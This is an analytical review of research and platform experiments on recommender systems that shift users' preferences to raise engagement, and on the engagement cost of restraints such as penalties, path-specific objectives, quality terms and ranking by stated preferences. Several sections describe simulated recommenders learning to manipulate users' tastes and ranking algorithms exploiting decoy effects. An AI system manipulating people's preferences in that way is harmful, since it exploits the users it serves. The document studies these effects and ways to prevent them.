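Users' tastes shift towards those they expect the feed to satisfy, an idea that Carroll and colleagues adapted from an economic model by Bernheim and colleagues. Users base this expectation on the latest feed, but exaggerate the share of its most common content. Someone whose feed is mostly football will expect even more football and find it convenient to like it.

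At each step, the recommender chooses one of six broad mixtures of content. The myopic and long-horizon versions are trained the same way, except that the myopic version ignores later rewards and the long-horizon version discounts them by 1% per step.

With a random feed, users' tastes stay fairly spread out but tend to drift towards 80°. The unpenalised long-horizon system moves nearly everyone to the opposite point, where they are more predictable. The myopic system pushes users in the same direction, but much less strongly. Carroll and colleagues ask how we would feel about this if the circle were a political axis.

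### What the penalty cost

The table gives the total over each user's session, averaged over 1,000 simulated sessions. For these results, the researchers trained and evaluated the systems with full access to the users' true preferences.

| Engagement valued by | Myopic, unpenalised | Long-horizon, unpenalised | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
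| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon system scores highest on ordinary engagement (first row), but its users end up choosing items with slightly negative value under their initial preferences. The penalty raises that value from −0.08 to 6.21 and reduces engagement by 29.5%, from 7.49 to 5.28.

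Carroll and colleagues describe this as a "slight expense" and write of "slightly lower engagement". Those descriptions fit the 7.5% drop from the unpenalised myopic system (5.71 to 5.28) much better than the 30% drop from the unpenalised long-horizon system. In this simulation, a platform that already plans over long horizons would lose much more engagement by adopting the penalty than a platform with a myopic feed would by switching to the penalised system. The myopic platform would, however, also forgo the 31% it could have gained by switching to unpenalised long-horizon training.

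The paper also reports that the unpenalised long-horizon system is 35% worse than the myopic one, which is 40% worse than the penalised one. These percentages come from the bottom row, which is the sum the penalised systems learned to maximise. Their high scores therefore show that training worked, but are little evidence of whether the sum is a good measure of what users want.

The penalised long-horizon system's recommendations were worth more under users' initial preferences (6.21) than under their current ones (5.28), so the "distance" from initial preferences is negative. The formula allows this because it subtracts one value from the other without taking the absolute difference. A user whose tastes had changed for reasons unrelated to the system would keep getting items that suit the old ones. Some of the lost engagement may come from not adapting to such changes, rather than from not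 shifting users' preferences.

A real company could not observe its users' preferences directly or train an untested system on them. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the training inside the learned user model and tested the resulting systems on the original simulated users. Engagement was 6.40 without the penalty and 5.48 with it, a loss of 14%. The gap is smaller than before mainly because the unpenalised system did worse, as the strategy it learned for exploiting the model's users transferred imperfectly. That system still did more damage than before. Its engagement, valued by users' initial preferences, was −1.24 instead of −0.08.

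The company would have to use the learned model for evaluation as well, and here the errors are large.

| Where the system trained | Penalty | True engagement | Estimated engagement | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulated users | No | 7.49 | 5.58 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Original simulated users | Yes | 5.28 | 5.42 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Learned user model | No | 6.40 | 6.49 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
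| Learned user model | Yes | 5.48 | 5.78 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The model's estimates of the sum correctly rank both penalised systems above both unpenalised ones, which is the comparison Carroll and colleagues emphasise. But they reverse the order of the two penalised systems, whose true sums are close, and make the unpenalised systems look considerably less harmful than they are. For the unpenalised system trained inside the model, estimated engagement valued by natural preferences is 1.48, when the true figure is −1.83. The model also underestimates how much engagement is lost by adding the penalty. In the first pair of rows, the estimated loss is about 3% and the true loss is 30%. A company that deployed both systems would soon discover this error by measuring engagement directly, but it would have no such opportunity to correct the underestimate of harm.

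### Myopic training as a remedy

If planning ahead creates the incentive to shift preferences, the simplest remedy is a myopic system, which does not plan ahead. In this simulation, the myopic system gets 24% less engagement than the unpenalised long-horizon system and protects users only partly. Its recommendations score 5.71 when judged by users' current preferences and 1.99 when judged by their initial ones, so it has shifted preferences a long way without being rewarded for doing so. It shows people what they are most likely to choose now, their tastes adapt, and the next feed builds on those changed tastes.

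Adding the penalty to the myopic system improves every row of the table. Engagement rises by 8.6%, from 5.71 to 6.20, although the system now optimises it less directly. This can happen when the system without the penalty doesn't maximise long-run engagement. But Carroll and colleagues warn that a penalised myopic system pursues the combined objective greedily, one step at a time, which leads to "somewhat arbitrary behavior". The same penalty could just as well reduce engagement in another environment.

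### Weaknesses of the simulation

Carroll and colleagues built the environment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they acknowledge that real settings may not have this property. They also put the profitable point at 270°, far from where users start and opposite the point users naturally drift to, which makes the conflict between engagement and safe shifts unusually stark. If users had naturally drifted towards 270° as well, the penalty would have reduced engagement less. We can therefore infer little about any actual platform from the 30% figure, though the mechanism behind it is quite general.

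The simulated users have to choose something from every feed and can't leave, so the simulation doesn't model retention. In reality, a system that annoyed people by ignoring their current tastes would lose some of them, and a system that manipulated them might lose others once they noticed. Carroll and colleagues say that adding an option to choose nothing would be straightforward.

The assumed choice rule is a deeper problem. The network's estimates stayed fairly accurate when the researchers gave it a moderately wrong version of the rule, but they got worse as the errors in the rule grew. A designer can detect a wrong rule if it leads to poor predictions of choices, but different sets of preferences can sometimes lead to the same choices, and then no amount of logged data will distinguish between them. The rule also assumes that people tend to pick what they prefer. For Kleinberg and colleagues'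 impulsive user, the network would infer the tastes of system 1, and the penalty would then discourage the recommender from changing them.

A random sample of everything uploaded to a video platform reflects what creators chose to upload, including a great deal of spam, and few people would call the tastes they developed from it natural. The method also needs data from a nearly random feed. In the simulation, half the training data came from a recommender that showed the uniform mixture 80% of the time, which made it relatively easy to predict the effects of a fully random feed. Most platforms have presumably never served many people a nearly random feed, and doing so would reduce engagement.

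Initial preferences avoid that difficulty, but a penalty based on them would discourage the recommender from helping someone move on from beginners' guitar lessons to jazz harmony. Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will penalise some harmless systems, and suggest that a large departure from the safe shifts should prompt further investigation. This seems a sensible use of the approach, because flagging a system for review requires less confidence in the baseline than using that baseline to penalise the system in training.

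### Removing the incentive

Farquhar and colleagues remove the recommender's incentive to change preferences, rather than penalising the changes. They call preferences a "delicate" part of the environment, meaning that it is hard to specify which ones are desirable and easy to do harm by influencing them on purpose. During training, the designer works out what the user's preferences would have been after some default action, and calculates the future reward as if the user had those preferences. The recommender still gets credit for clicks that come from serving the user's tastes well, but not for clicks that come from changing them. They call this a path-specific objective, because it counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward by permitted causal paths.

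Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the path-specific objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way, because its training scores the short way as if the person were still there. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Its reward in the normal case is 90% lower than the ordinary agent's, but Farquhar and colleagues do not consider this a defect, because the reward never included the person's interests. The 30% in Carroll and colleagues' simulation could similarly be read as partly measuring how much the recommender had been gaining by changing people.

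Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the default preferences: simulate them under a trusted policy such as random recommendations, apply a rule for how preferences usually evolve, or hold them fixed. The first and third closely resemble Carroll and colleagues' two safe shifts, but Carroll and colleagues also reward engagement under current preferences, which leaves the recommender some incentive to change them.

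All three versions reduced preference drift in Krueger and colleagues' simulation, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Accuracy is not the same as total engagement, so this doesn't show that a platform could use the method without losing engagement. Some drift also remained, because users in this simulation always become more interested in what they see. Even random recommendations shift their preferences, and an accurate recommender shifts them faster because it keeps returning to the same topics. Removing the incentive to shift preferences makes a system safe only if its side effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call an environment stable if it has this property, and say that nobody yet knows how to prove that one does.

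Krueger and colleagues had proposed another remedy: repeatedly moving each recommender to a different population so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. When Farquhar and colleagues tested this, there was less drift at first. But the variety of users also made the recommender more accurate, and in the end there was more drift than before.

Everitt and colleagues had earlier proposed learning a model of the user's preferences, freezing it, and rewarding the recommender according to the frozen version. They also proposed using the preferences the user would have had without ever encountering the system. Farquhar and colleagues treat both ideas as ways of choosing the default. A frozen model gets out of date, but the designer can limit this by updating and refreezing it at each decision. The recommender then adapts to changes that have already happened and gains nothing from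 planning new ones.

All of this still requires a user model. Beyond a single step, even randomised experiments cannot in general identify the path-specific effect, because nobody can observe a user who has received one sequence of recommendations but has the preferences that another would have produced. Designers need a simulator and further assumptions about how its parts behave, so the errors in the second table above would be a problem here too.

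### Users who want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that the approaches of Carroll, Farquhar and Everitt all overlook meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Ashton and Franklin say that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. He would be grateful to a recommender that gradually changed his taste. Somebody with a guilty pleasure, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, has a preference they would rather not have. People also care about how their tastes change. They usually welcome changes that come from learning or experience they sought out, and resent changes that somebody else engineered without permission. Ashton and Franklin write that causal analysis alone is not enough to tell these cases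 apart.

They propose that recommenders consult users. A recommender that could predict how an item would affect someone's tastes could ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show people what it has inferred about them. If it has inferred from a few evenings' viewing that a user loves 1970s musicals, the user could tell it that those evenings were unusual.

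Ashton and Franklin admit that this would not end manipulation, because a recommender might first change users' meta-preferences and then obtain their sincere consent. They expect meta-preferences to be harder to change. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what somebody wants for lunch but probably not their wish to be healthy. How much harder meta-preferences are to change is an open question, and they have no data on it.

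The objection seems strongest against Carroll and colleagues' penalty, which discourages the mushroom campaign. Under the path-specific objective, the recommender would only lack a reason to attempt it. The mushroom hater would get no help, but his tastes could change by other means, and the recommender would then follow them. Carroll and colleagues could reply that they describe their list of safe shifts as incomplete, and that a platform could add any change a user has asked for. Consent would also require predicting the effect of a recommendation before making it, which their user model is meant to do.

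Meta-preferences also affect the estimate of lost engagement. If users would have welcomed some of the changes that the penalty prevented, the system could have kept part of the 30% without manipulating anybody. The simulated users have no views about their own tastes, so there is no way to tell how large that part is.

### Measuring manipulation in ranking algorithms

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, tested existing algorithms for manipulation. They first showed every simulated user each item on its own, recorded the chance of a click, and counted the items with the highest chances as that user's favourites. An algorithm then ranked the items, and the researchers regarded it as manipulative if the click rate rose while the share of clicks going to favourites fell.

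One of their examples uses the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior option makes a similar one look better. A traveller can choose a fast, expensive form of transport or a slow, cheap one, and slightly prefers the fast one. The list also contains a third option, the decoy, which is slower and more expensive than the cheap one. Putting the cheap option and the decoy at the top raises the click rate only from 25.6% to 26.4%, but cuts the fast option's share of clicks from 50% to 24%.

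They combine the two changes into a manipulation score,

exp( max{(F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F), 0} + max{(C − C₀)/(C₀ + C), 0} ),

where C is the click rate, F is the favourites' share, and C₀ and F₀ are the same quantities when the list follows the user's initial preferences. A score of 1 means no manipulation. The decoy list scores about 1.44, almost entirely because of the lost favourites. By this formula, a bad ranking that buried people's favourites and gained no clicks would also score above 1, although Zhu and colleagues say they are interested only in manipulation that works.

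Their experiments also estimate how much engagement is lost through restraint. The table compares ranking by initial preferences with the trained algorithm that got the most clicks and with a strategy that optimises only for clicks. The favourites' share is in brackets.

| Simulated users | Ranking by initial preferences | Trained algorithm | Strategy pursuing clicks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to search logs | 19.6% (84%) | 20.3% (73%) | 23.2% (55%) |
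| Model fitted to logs from online games | 43.8% (100%) | 48.6% (64%) | 55.2% (57%) |
| Invented users with ten topics | 36.3% (67%) | 38.3% (32%) | 38.6% (28%) |

Ranking by initial preferences gets about 16%, 21% and 6% fewer clicks than the strategies that pursue clicks alone, and about 3%, 10% and 5% fewer than the trained algorithms. As in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, restraint seems to lose many more clicks when compared with a system that exploits users as fully as possible, at least for the two models fitted to logs.

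The trained algorithms learned to predict clicks from past data, which shaped much of their behaviour. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of this data that a manipulative strategy had collected, and in general, a larger share produced a more manipulative algorithm. When manipulative data dominated, algorithms that could model how items on a list affect each other, or take account of a user's recent clicks, picked up the manipulative patterns more readily. This is another problem with myopic training as a remedy, because a model that only predicts the next click can still learn manipulative behaviour from data collected by an earlier model that planned ahead.

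Zhu and colleagues overstate their evidence when they conclude that real users can be manipulated in these ways. The users in the first two rows are models fitted to real logs, and an ordering that exploits a quirk of the model might not affect a person. In the journal version, *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024), they state the main finding a little more cautiously, writing that a high click rate does not "necessarily" reflect a better understanding of users' initial preferences.

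They also judge preferences by behaviour. A click on an item displayed alone measures its immediate appeal, so gossip could easily be somebody's favourite, and a documentary that the person was glad to discover would count against the algorithm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object to equating manipulation with any significant change in preference. Their objection applies to a second measure in the benchmark, which runs from 0 if a user's ranking of favourites stays the same to 1 if it changes completely. In the experiment with game data, this measure reached 0.77 when the recommender pursued only clicks and 0.65 when it just followed users' initial preferences, so most of the change would have happened anyway.

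Researchers can avoid inventing users by studying data from a real platform, but outsiders see only part of that data. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examines whether Amazon's book recommendations made it harder over the years for customers to change their preferences, using a measure called "barrier to exit". The researchers could access only a biased fraction of the data that feeds the recommender. A platform has all of its own data and could check a user model like Carroll and colleagues' by giving a small random group a different feed and comparing their choices with the model's forecast. That would test predictions of behaviour, but the company would still have to ask people whether they were happy with how their tastes had changed.

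## What platforms found when they ranked for more than engagement

Experiments on simulated users give only an indication of how much engagement a platform would lose by adopting a restraint. Large platforms constantly test changes on real users but publish few of the results, so the public record consists of research papers, remarks by executives and leaked internal documents. Cunningham and colleagues collected much of it in their workshop paper, along with statements from practitioners at companies they don't name. These tests show what happened when a platform stopped ranking by predicted engagement or also gave weight to something else, but none was designed to measure manipulation.

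### Giving up engagement ranking

The simplest alternative to ranking by engagement is a chronological feed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to one for three months around the 2020 US election. Time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. These results, published in *Science*, are among the best documented on the subject.

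The chronological feeds were not obviously better for users, who saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, although they saw less uncivil content on Facebook. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the share of untrustworthy posts rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. If the number of posts people saw on Facebook fell by 20%, as their time there did, they still saw about 36% more untrustworthy posts in total (1.7 × 0.8 = 1.36). Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* attributes the increase to the absence of Meta's usual algorithm, which demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation. The 20% loss of time was therefore measured against a feed that already gave up some engagement for quality, and the chronological feed lacked at least part of that protection.

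On Twitter, the group that had been on a chronological timeline since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than the group with a ranked one. According to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Twitter showed both groups advertisements, hid or labelled posts that broke its rules, and let everyone block and mute. Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, used data from November 2021 to compare how often the two groups saw insults and similar posts that broke no rule. The rate was about 8% higher on the chronological timeline, but people there saw fewer posts, so they saw less abuse in total. Together, the two figures imply that they saw roughly a third fewer of these posts. The drop in use therefore outweighed the worse mix of posts, which was probably not the case on Facebook.

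A chronological setting also changes only part of what people see in an app. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) used a browser extension to record what people saw on Twitter and found that more than half of the tweets appeared outside the timeline, in places the setting doesn't affect.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on X without the company's involvement, by asking people to use only one of X's two feeds. About 5,000 active US users kept to their assigned feed for seven weeks and answered surveys before and after (University of St.Gallen, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*). According to Nature Asia's summary (2026), users on the algorithmic feed engaged more, adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Turning the algorithm off for people who already used it had little effect on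 their political views or on whom they followed.

This asymmetry complicates using the chronological feed as a baseline, because users keep the accounts that the ranking led them to follow, and posts from those accounts then fill the chronological feed. This may partly explain why Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge after three months. Both experiments concentrated on political outcomes, so they give little evidence about whether people who spent a fifth less time on Facebook were glad of it.

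### Adding quality to the ranking

Most large platforms still rank by predicted engagement but add quality scores to it. An item's quality score is the same for every viewer and may come from paid raters, a classifier or a fixed rule. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice.

Many practitioners at the workshop had found that low-quality items tend to attract more engagement, so giving weight to quality should reduce engagement at first. In a leaked analysis from 2020, Facebook found that users were less likely than average to consider posts with very high reach good for the world, and more likely to consider them bad for it. The strength of this relationship is hard to estimate from a live feed, because a ranking that uses both quality and predicted engagement shows a low-quality post only if its predicted engagement is very high. Low quality and high engagement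 will therefore be correlated among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated among all the posts available to rank.

Cunningham and colleagues cite three changes for which both an early and a later result are public.

| Change | Early result | Later result | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2012: rank by clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone | Clicks fell | Retention rose | Company statement |
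| YouTube: demote "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered after three months and rose relative to a holdout group | Executive quoted in a book |
| Facebook: remove some quality terms for a random group of users | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years | Leaked document for the early result, a journalist's book for the later one |

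The 2012 change replaced one measure of engagement with a mixture of two, so it is weak evidence about restraint. A user who clicks on a misleading thumbnail and leaves after five seconds counts as a success under the old measure and hardly counts under the new one. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users can watch longer either because they want more of the content or because it is hard to stop watching. The rise in retention suggests that they wanted more of it, at least if users foresee their own lapses in self-control.

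The demotion of trashy videos is closer to a real restraint, since YouTube overrode what people were watching. The figures come from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube executive, and appear in a book by the investor John Doerr. Watch time "recovered" in the sense that the rate of viewing had caught up by the third month, but YouTube had still lost some viewing before then. For example, if watch time had been down 0.5% for six weeks and then returned to normal, YouTube would have lost 3% of one week's viewing. A lasting gain of 0.1% would make up for that in about 30 weeks. The size of the actual gain isn't public.

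In a test known internally as the "minimal integrity holdout", Facebook kept most users on the normal ranking and removed quality terms for the rest. Disabling the terms against clickbait and against "ad farms", sites built mainly to carry advertisements, had the biggest impact. Users without the quality terms were more active by most metrics after a month, but less active after two years. This matches the reversal YouTube found when it added a restraint, which is reassuring. However, neither result comes with a margin of error, and the size of Facebook's two-year difference isn't given. The rest of Facebook's feed presumably also changed over the two years, so the one-month and two-year measurements may not compare quite the same pair of feeds.

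### Why short tests mislead

A worse feed can change how much people do on each visit within days, but it takes longer to change how often they visit, because they first have to notice that the feed is worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that removing quality terms immediately raises each user's activity by 0.4% but makes an extra 0.1% of users quit every month. After two weeks, total activity is up by about 0.35%, and a team would probably launch the change. The gain is gone after four months, and after two years activity is down by about 2%.

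A typical launch test would therefore record nearly all of the gain and almost none of the loss. Long holdouts detect the loss, but it is harder to act on because they measure all of a team's changes together and cannot by themselves identify which one drove people away.

Short tests can also understate how much engagement a platform loses through restraint. In Facebook's 2018 test of a partly chronological feed, time spent was still falling when the test ended, presumably because people who find less of interest in a feed take time to give up on it. Effects on habit arrive late, whether they increase or reduce use. A company that expected every kind of restraint to lead to a recovery like YouTube's would be badly wrong about chronological feeds.

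### Meaningful social interactions and user surveys

In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), such as conversations in the comments. Comments are also engagement, so the company mainly changed which kinds of engagement it favoured. But it presented the change as good for people and ran unusually large surveys about it. Cunningham and colleagues report the survey results from leaked documents, but give no figure for the effect on engagement.

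One test against a holdout group found that MSI ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, or one extra person in a thousand if one in five had given that answer before. A survey of 100,000 people that used a six-month holdout for comparison found no difference in general well-being. Results for satisfaction with the news feed, and for whether it showed people important to the user, were barely significant or not significant. According to a 2020 Facebook document, such measures are "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

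Academic experiments have produced similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 users that cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including polarisation and belief in false claims. If half the users were in each group, the experiment could reliably detect an effect as small as about 0.037 standard deviations, so a large effect on attitudes over the study period is unlikely.

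Effects above 0.05 SD are rare partly because a ranking change is a small part of a person's life. It doesn't change users' jobs, friends or health, and they still use the same app with mostly the same accounts in it. If quitting a platform altogether improved well-being by 0.1 SD, and a new ranking removed a fifth of the harm, the effect would be 0.02 SD, and a company would need 40,000 survey responses in each group to detect it reliably. Most platforms never collect that many, and practitioners said that only the largest could hope to move such measures in an experiment.

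An average can also hide a serious effect on a few people. Diet videos are harmless to most viewers but may harm someone with an eating disorder. If a ranking change improved well-being by 0.3 SD for one user in ten and did nothing for the rest, the average effect would be 0.03 SD, and a test would need about 17,800 people per group to detect it. If the company could identify the affected users in advance and test only them, it would need about 180 per group. YouTube has taken a version of this approach, adjusting its recommender to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it.

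Platform changes affect users' answers about specific experiences more readily than their answers about general well-being. Meta regularly asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had experienced problems such as bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. In 2020, Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe, though no less common. Hiding the number of likes on posts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. One platform told the workshop that it had been able to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but had found it very hard to make anyone happier overall. A platform can therefore probably measure whether it has removed a particular harm, but only if it has already thought to ask users about that harm.

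### Ranking for retention

Short-term engagement can be a poor guide to long-term use, but ranking directly by long-term use is difficult. A return visit happens days later and has many possible causes, so platforms can rarely tell from the data which recommendation led to it. They therefore look for earlier actions that predict long-term use. Practitioners at the workshop generally found "active" engagement (writing a long comment, reposting with added text, bookmarking, or following the author) more valuable for this than a quick tap.

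Pinterest, where people save images called Pins to personal boards, has published two attempts. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a saved Pin is more valuable if the user goes back to it, as someone might with a recipe. They trained the ranking model to predict whether a user would save a Pin and revisit it, and gave this prediction 1.27 times the weight of an ordinary save. A revisit could mean tapping on the Pin within about a week or just scrolling past it on one's own board the same day. Users revisited about 26% of saved Pins by scrolling past them and only 9% by tapping on them, so much of what the model learned to predict was scrolling.

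The test ran from 29 April to 26 June 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. The new ranking raised saves by 0.94%, total time spent by 0.39% and the number of active users by 0.1% compared with the existing one. The last increase is tiny, but groups this large are enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.001 SD. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure welfare. Saves grew most for topics like beauty and architecture, and did worst for topics like finance and health. Jiang and colleagues note that people often save Pins about health or parenting but seldom revisit them, perhaps because those topics call for action in real life. A ranking that favours revisits doesn't count the benefit to a user who follows an exercise tip without looking at it again.

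Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, searched more widely for behaviour that predicts retention. They studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks, and looked at what the roughly 4% who became active on at least three days a week had done beforehand. Saving Pins and following long chains of related ones, which Pinterest calls a "rabbit hole", predicted the increase. Clicks and light browsing across many topics also seemed to predict it, but not after the researchers adjusted for how many Pins each person had seen. Their model's overall accuracy was modest. Given one user who became more active and one who didn't, it would correctly identify which was which 65–70% of the time.

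They then rewarded the ranking for deeper sessions and penalised Pins that people opened and abandoned almost immediately. Most tests lasted three or four weeks, and the main gains were between 0.1% and 0.5%. The first version of the penalty, which treated anything under a second as abandoned, improved the overall figures for the home feed. Longer measurement showed that engagement and retention were falling among less active users. Half a second was a better cutoff for them. The penalty had also drawn activity away from other parts of the app. A second version with separate cutoffs raised total time spent by 0.35% without these losses, and users hid and reported fewer Pins. This is one of the few documented cases of a company catching a misleading test, which it did only because the team kept measuring and looked at different kinds of users separately.

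Wang and colleagues also doubled the training weight of Pins that users engaged with outside their known interests. The share of weekly users with at least two kinds of use for Pinterest rose by 0.18%. The change amounts to deliberately widening users' interests because people with more interests tend to come back. Many users would probably call this discovery, though Pinterest did not ask them, but Carroll and colleagues' penalty would discourage it if the new interests departed from the shifts it treats as safe.

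*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) reports a test of ranking for retention on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese service where recruiters browse recommended candidates and message some of them. The old ranking favoured candidates who were most likely to be contacted and to reply, so attention went to people who already had plenty of it, and those with few matches tended to leave. The new ranking raised the scores of suitable candidates who had recently received fewer than three messages, but raised them less for those who already appeared near the top of many recruiters' lists.

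About 3,000 recruiters used each version of the ranking from 10 November to 8 December 2025. The odds that a candidate would stop logging in were 4.3% lower with the new ranking, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.128). The 95% confidence interval implied by that p-value runs from about 10% lower odds to 1% higher. Many candidates were also shown to recruiters in both groups, which makes the comparison less clear. There were 5.4% more matches with the new ranking, but this difference was not significant either, and there was no sign that companies left. Overall, the experiment found no clear loss of engagement or improvement in retention.

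### Does good ranking pay for itself?

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that giving positive weight to quality often significantly increases long-term retention. If so, a platform could benefit from improving its feed, and the conflict between engagement and welfare would largely be an artefact of two-week tests. The published evidence supports this for restraints on clickbait and similar content, but it is much less certain for other restraints.

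Companies choose what to disclose, and an executive has more reason to mention a quality change that lowered engagement by 0.5% if engagement later recovered than if it never did. Some less flattering results are still published. Jiang and colleagues mention in passing that Pinterest's earlier attempts to diversify recommendations had reduced clicks and saves by more than 1%, and Ute and colleagues published their inconclusive test in full. But the workshop's conclusion rests mainly on the general belief of its participants, who had seen far more tests than they could discuss. Their experience deserves some weight, although outsiders can't check it.

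Even if every company published all its results, a selection effect would remain. A platform that cares about retention will adopt the quality terms that raise it, and may well stop adding them once they no longer do. The successes will therefore be changes that were worth making on commercial grounds. They offer little evidence of what a stronger restraint, such as also demoting videos that people reliably return to and regret, would cost the platform.

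The widespread use of quality terms also doesn't prove that they increase retention, because platforms have other reasons for using them. Cunningham and colleagues mention advertisers, regulators, app stores, the press and ethical conviction. A company might keep a term that reduced watch time by 0.3% if it stopped a large advertiser from leaving.

The best evidence against the optimistic view comes from outside the companies. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and their own posts became less toxic. Six weeks may be too short for usage to recover, since YouTube's watch time took up to three months to do so, and a platform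 could choose better replacements for the posts it removed. But the users also shifted towards social media that the extension didn't cover. A platform that cleans up alone may therefore lose business to its rivals, even if platforms would lose much less by all cleaning up together.

Even where retention clearly rises, it is unclear how much of the increase users would endorse. Wang and colleagues found that people with longer sessions came back sooner, by a median of about two hours at the five-minute mark, and treated longer sessions as a step towards retention. They acknowledge that the association isn't causal, and a strong habit could produce both long sessions and quick returns. Retention is even more ambiguous on a job site. Ute and colleagues counted anyone who didn't log in for four weeks as lost, which would include a person who had just found a job.

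## The 2023 Twitter audit and ranking by what users say they want

Retention and time spent cannot show whether people wanted the posts that kept them on a platform. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study that asked Twitter users directly, a few months before Twitter became X. Users rated posts from Twitter's engagement-ranked feed and from a chronological one. The researchers then used the ratings to build a third feed based on what users said they wanted.

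### How the audit worked

Between 11 and 27 February 2023, 806 US Twitter users installed a browser extension that hid the page while it copied the first ten posts of their engagement-ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest posts from the accounts each person followed. On average, 2.35 of the ten posts appeared in both feeds, so participants rated about 18 posts each time, shown in random order. People could take part up to four times, so the final data contain 1,730 pairs of feeds.

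For each post, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, and how the post made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter, answering "yes", "indifferent" or "no". If they considered a post political, they judged which way it leaned, whether it attacked the opposing side, and whether it changed how they felt about people on the left and right. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which kept them from picking the most striking of their 26 outcomes after seeing the results.

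Posts in the engagement-ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 SD, or about 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The SD is that of participants' averages in the chronological feed. At least slight anger appeared in 26% of posts in the ranked feed, compared with 18% in the chronological one. Posts hostile to the author's political out-group made up about 11.6% of the ranked feed and 8.5% of the chronological one, a difference of 0.24 SD. Ranking changes rarely shift well-being or polarisation by more than 0.05 SD. The effects here are much larger, but they are effects on the content of the feed, which ranking controls directly.

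Readers felt angrier (0.27 SD) and somewhat happier (0.12 SD) with the ranked posts, and worse about their political out-group (0.17 SD). Milli and colleagues had predicted less anger among readers because they expected a platform that tests for retention to favour posts that make people feel good. Separate labels from GPT-4 showed similar increases in post authors' anger and hostility, so the differences don't depend only on how participants read the posts.

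### Two preference figures

Participants' wish to see the posts was 0.06 SD higher for the ranked feed overall but 0.18 SD lower for its political posts.

| Wanted posts like this? | All posts, chronological | All posts, ranked | Political posts, chronological | Political posts, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 62.6% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Indifferent | 24.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| No | 13.4% | 13.3% | 16.2% | 22.0% |

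The two figures are consistent because most posts weren't political. The audit's hostility figures imply that roughly a quarter were. If "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, the average rating of political posts was 0.065 lower in the ranked feed, while the average for all posts was 0.023 higher. The average for nonpolitical posts must then have been about 0.05 higher, or 0.15 SD. This is a rough estimate because the political comparison covers only people who had political posts in both feeds.

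Engagement seems to have been a reasonable guide to what people wanted from sport or entertainment, but a poor one for politics. Some platforms apparently reached a similar view. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts in 2021, and two other platforms at their workshop also ranked political and health content differently.

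The failure was fairly modest. Out of a hundred political posts, the ranked feed contained about six more that the user didn't want, and users still wanted more than half of the political posts it showed them. Twitter's own tests found that people spent longer on the ranked feed, so the result is consistent with a feed that exploits impulses. But people may also tell a researcher that they dislike political fights when they enjoy them. The audit captured each feed at a single moment, so it can't show whether the ranking had changed anyone's tastes.

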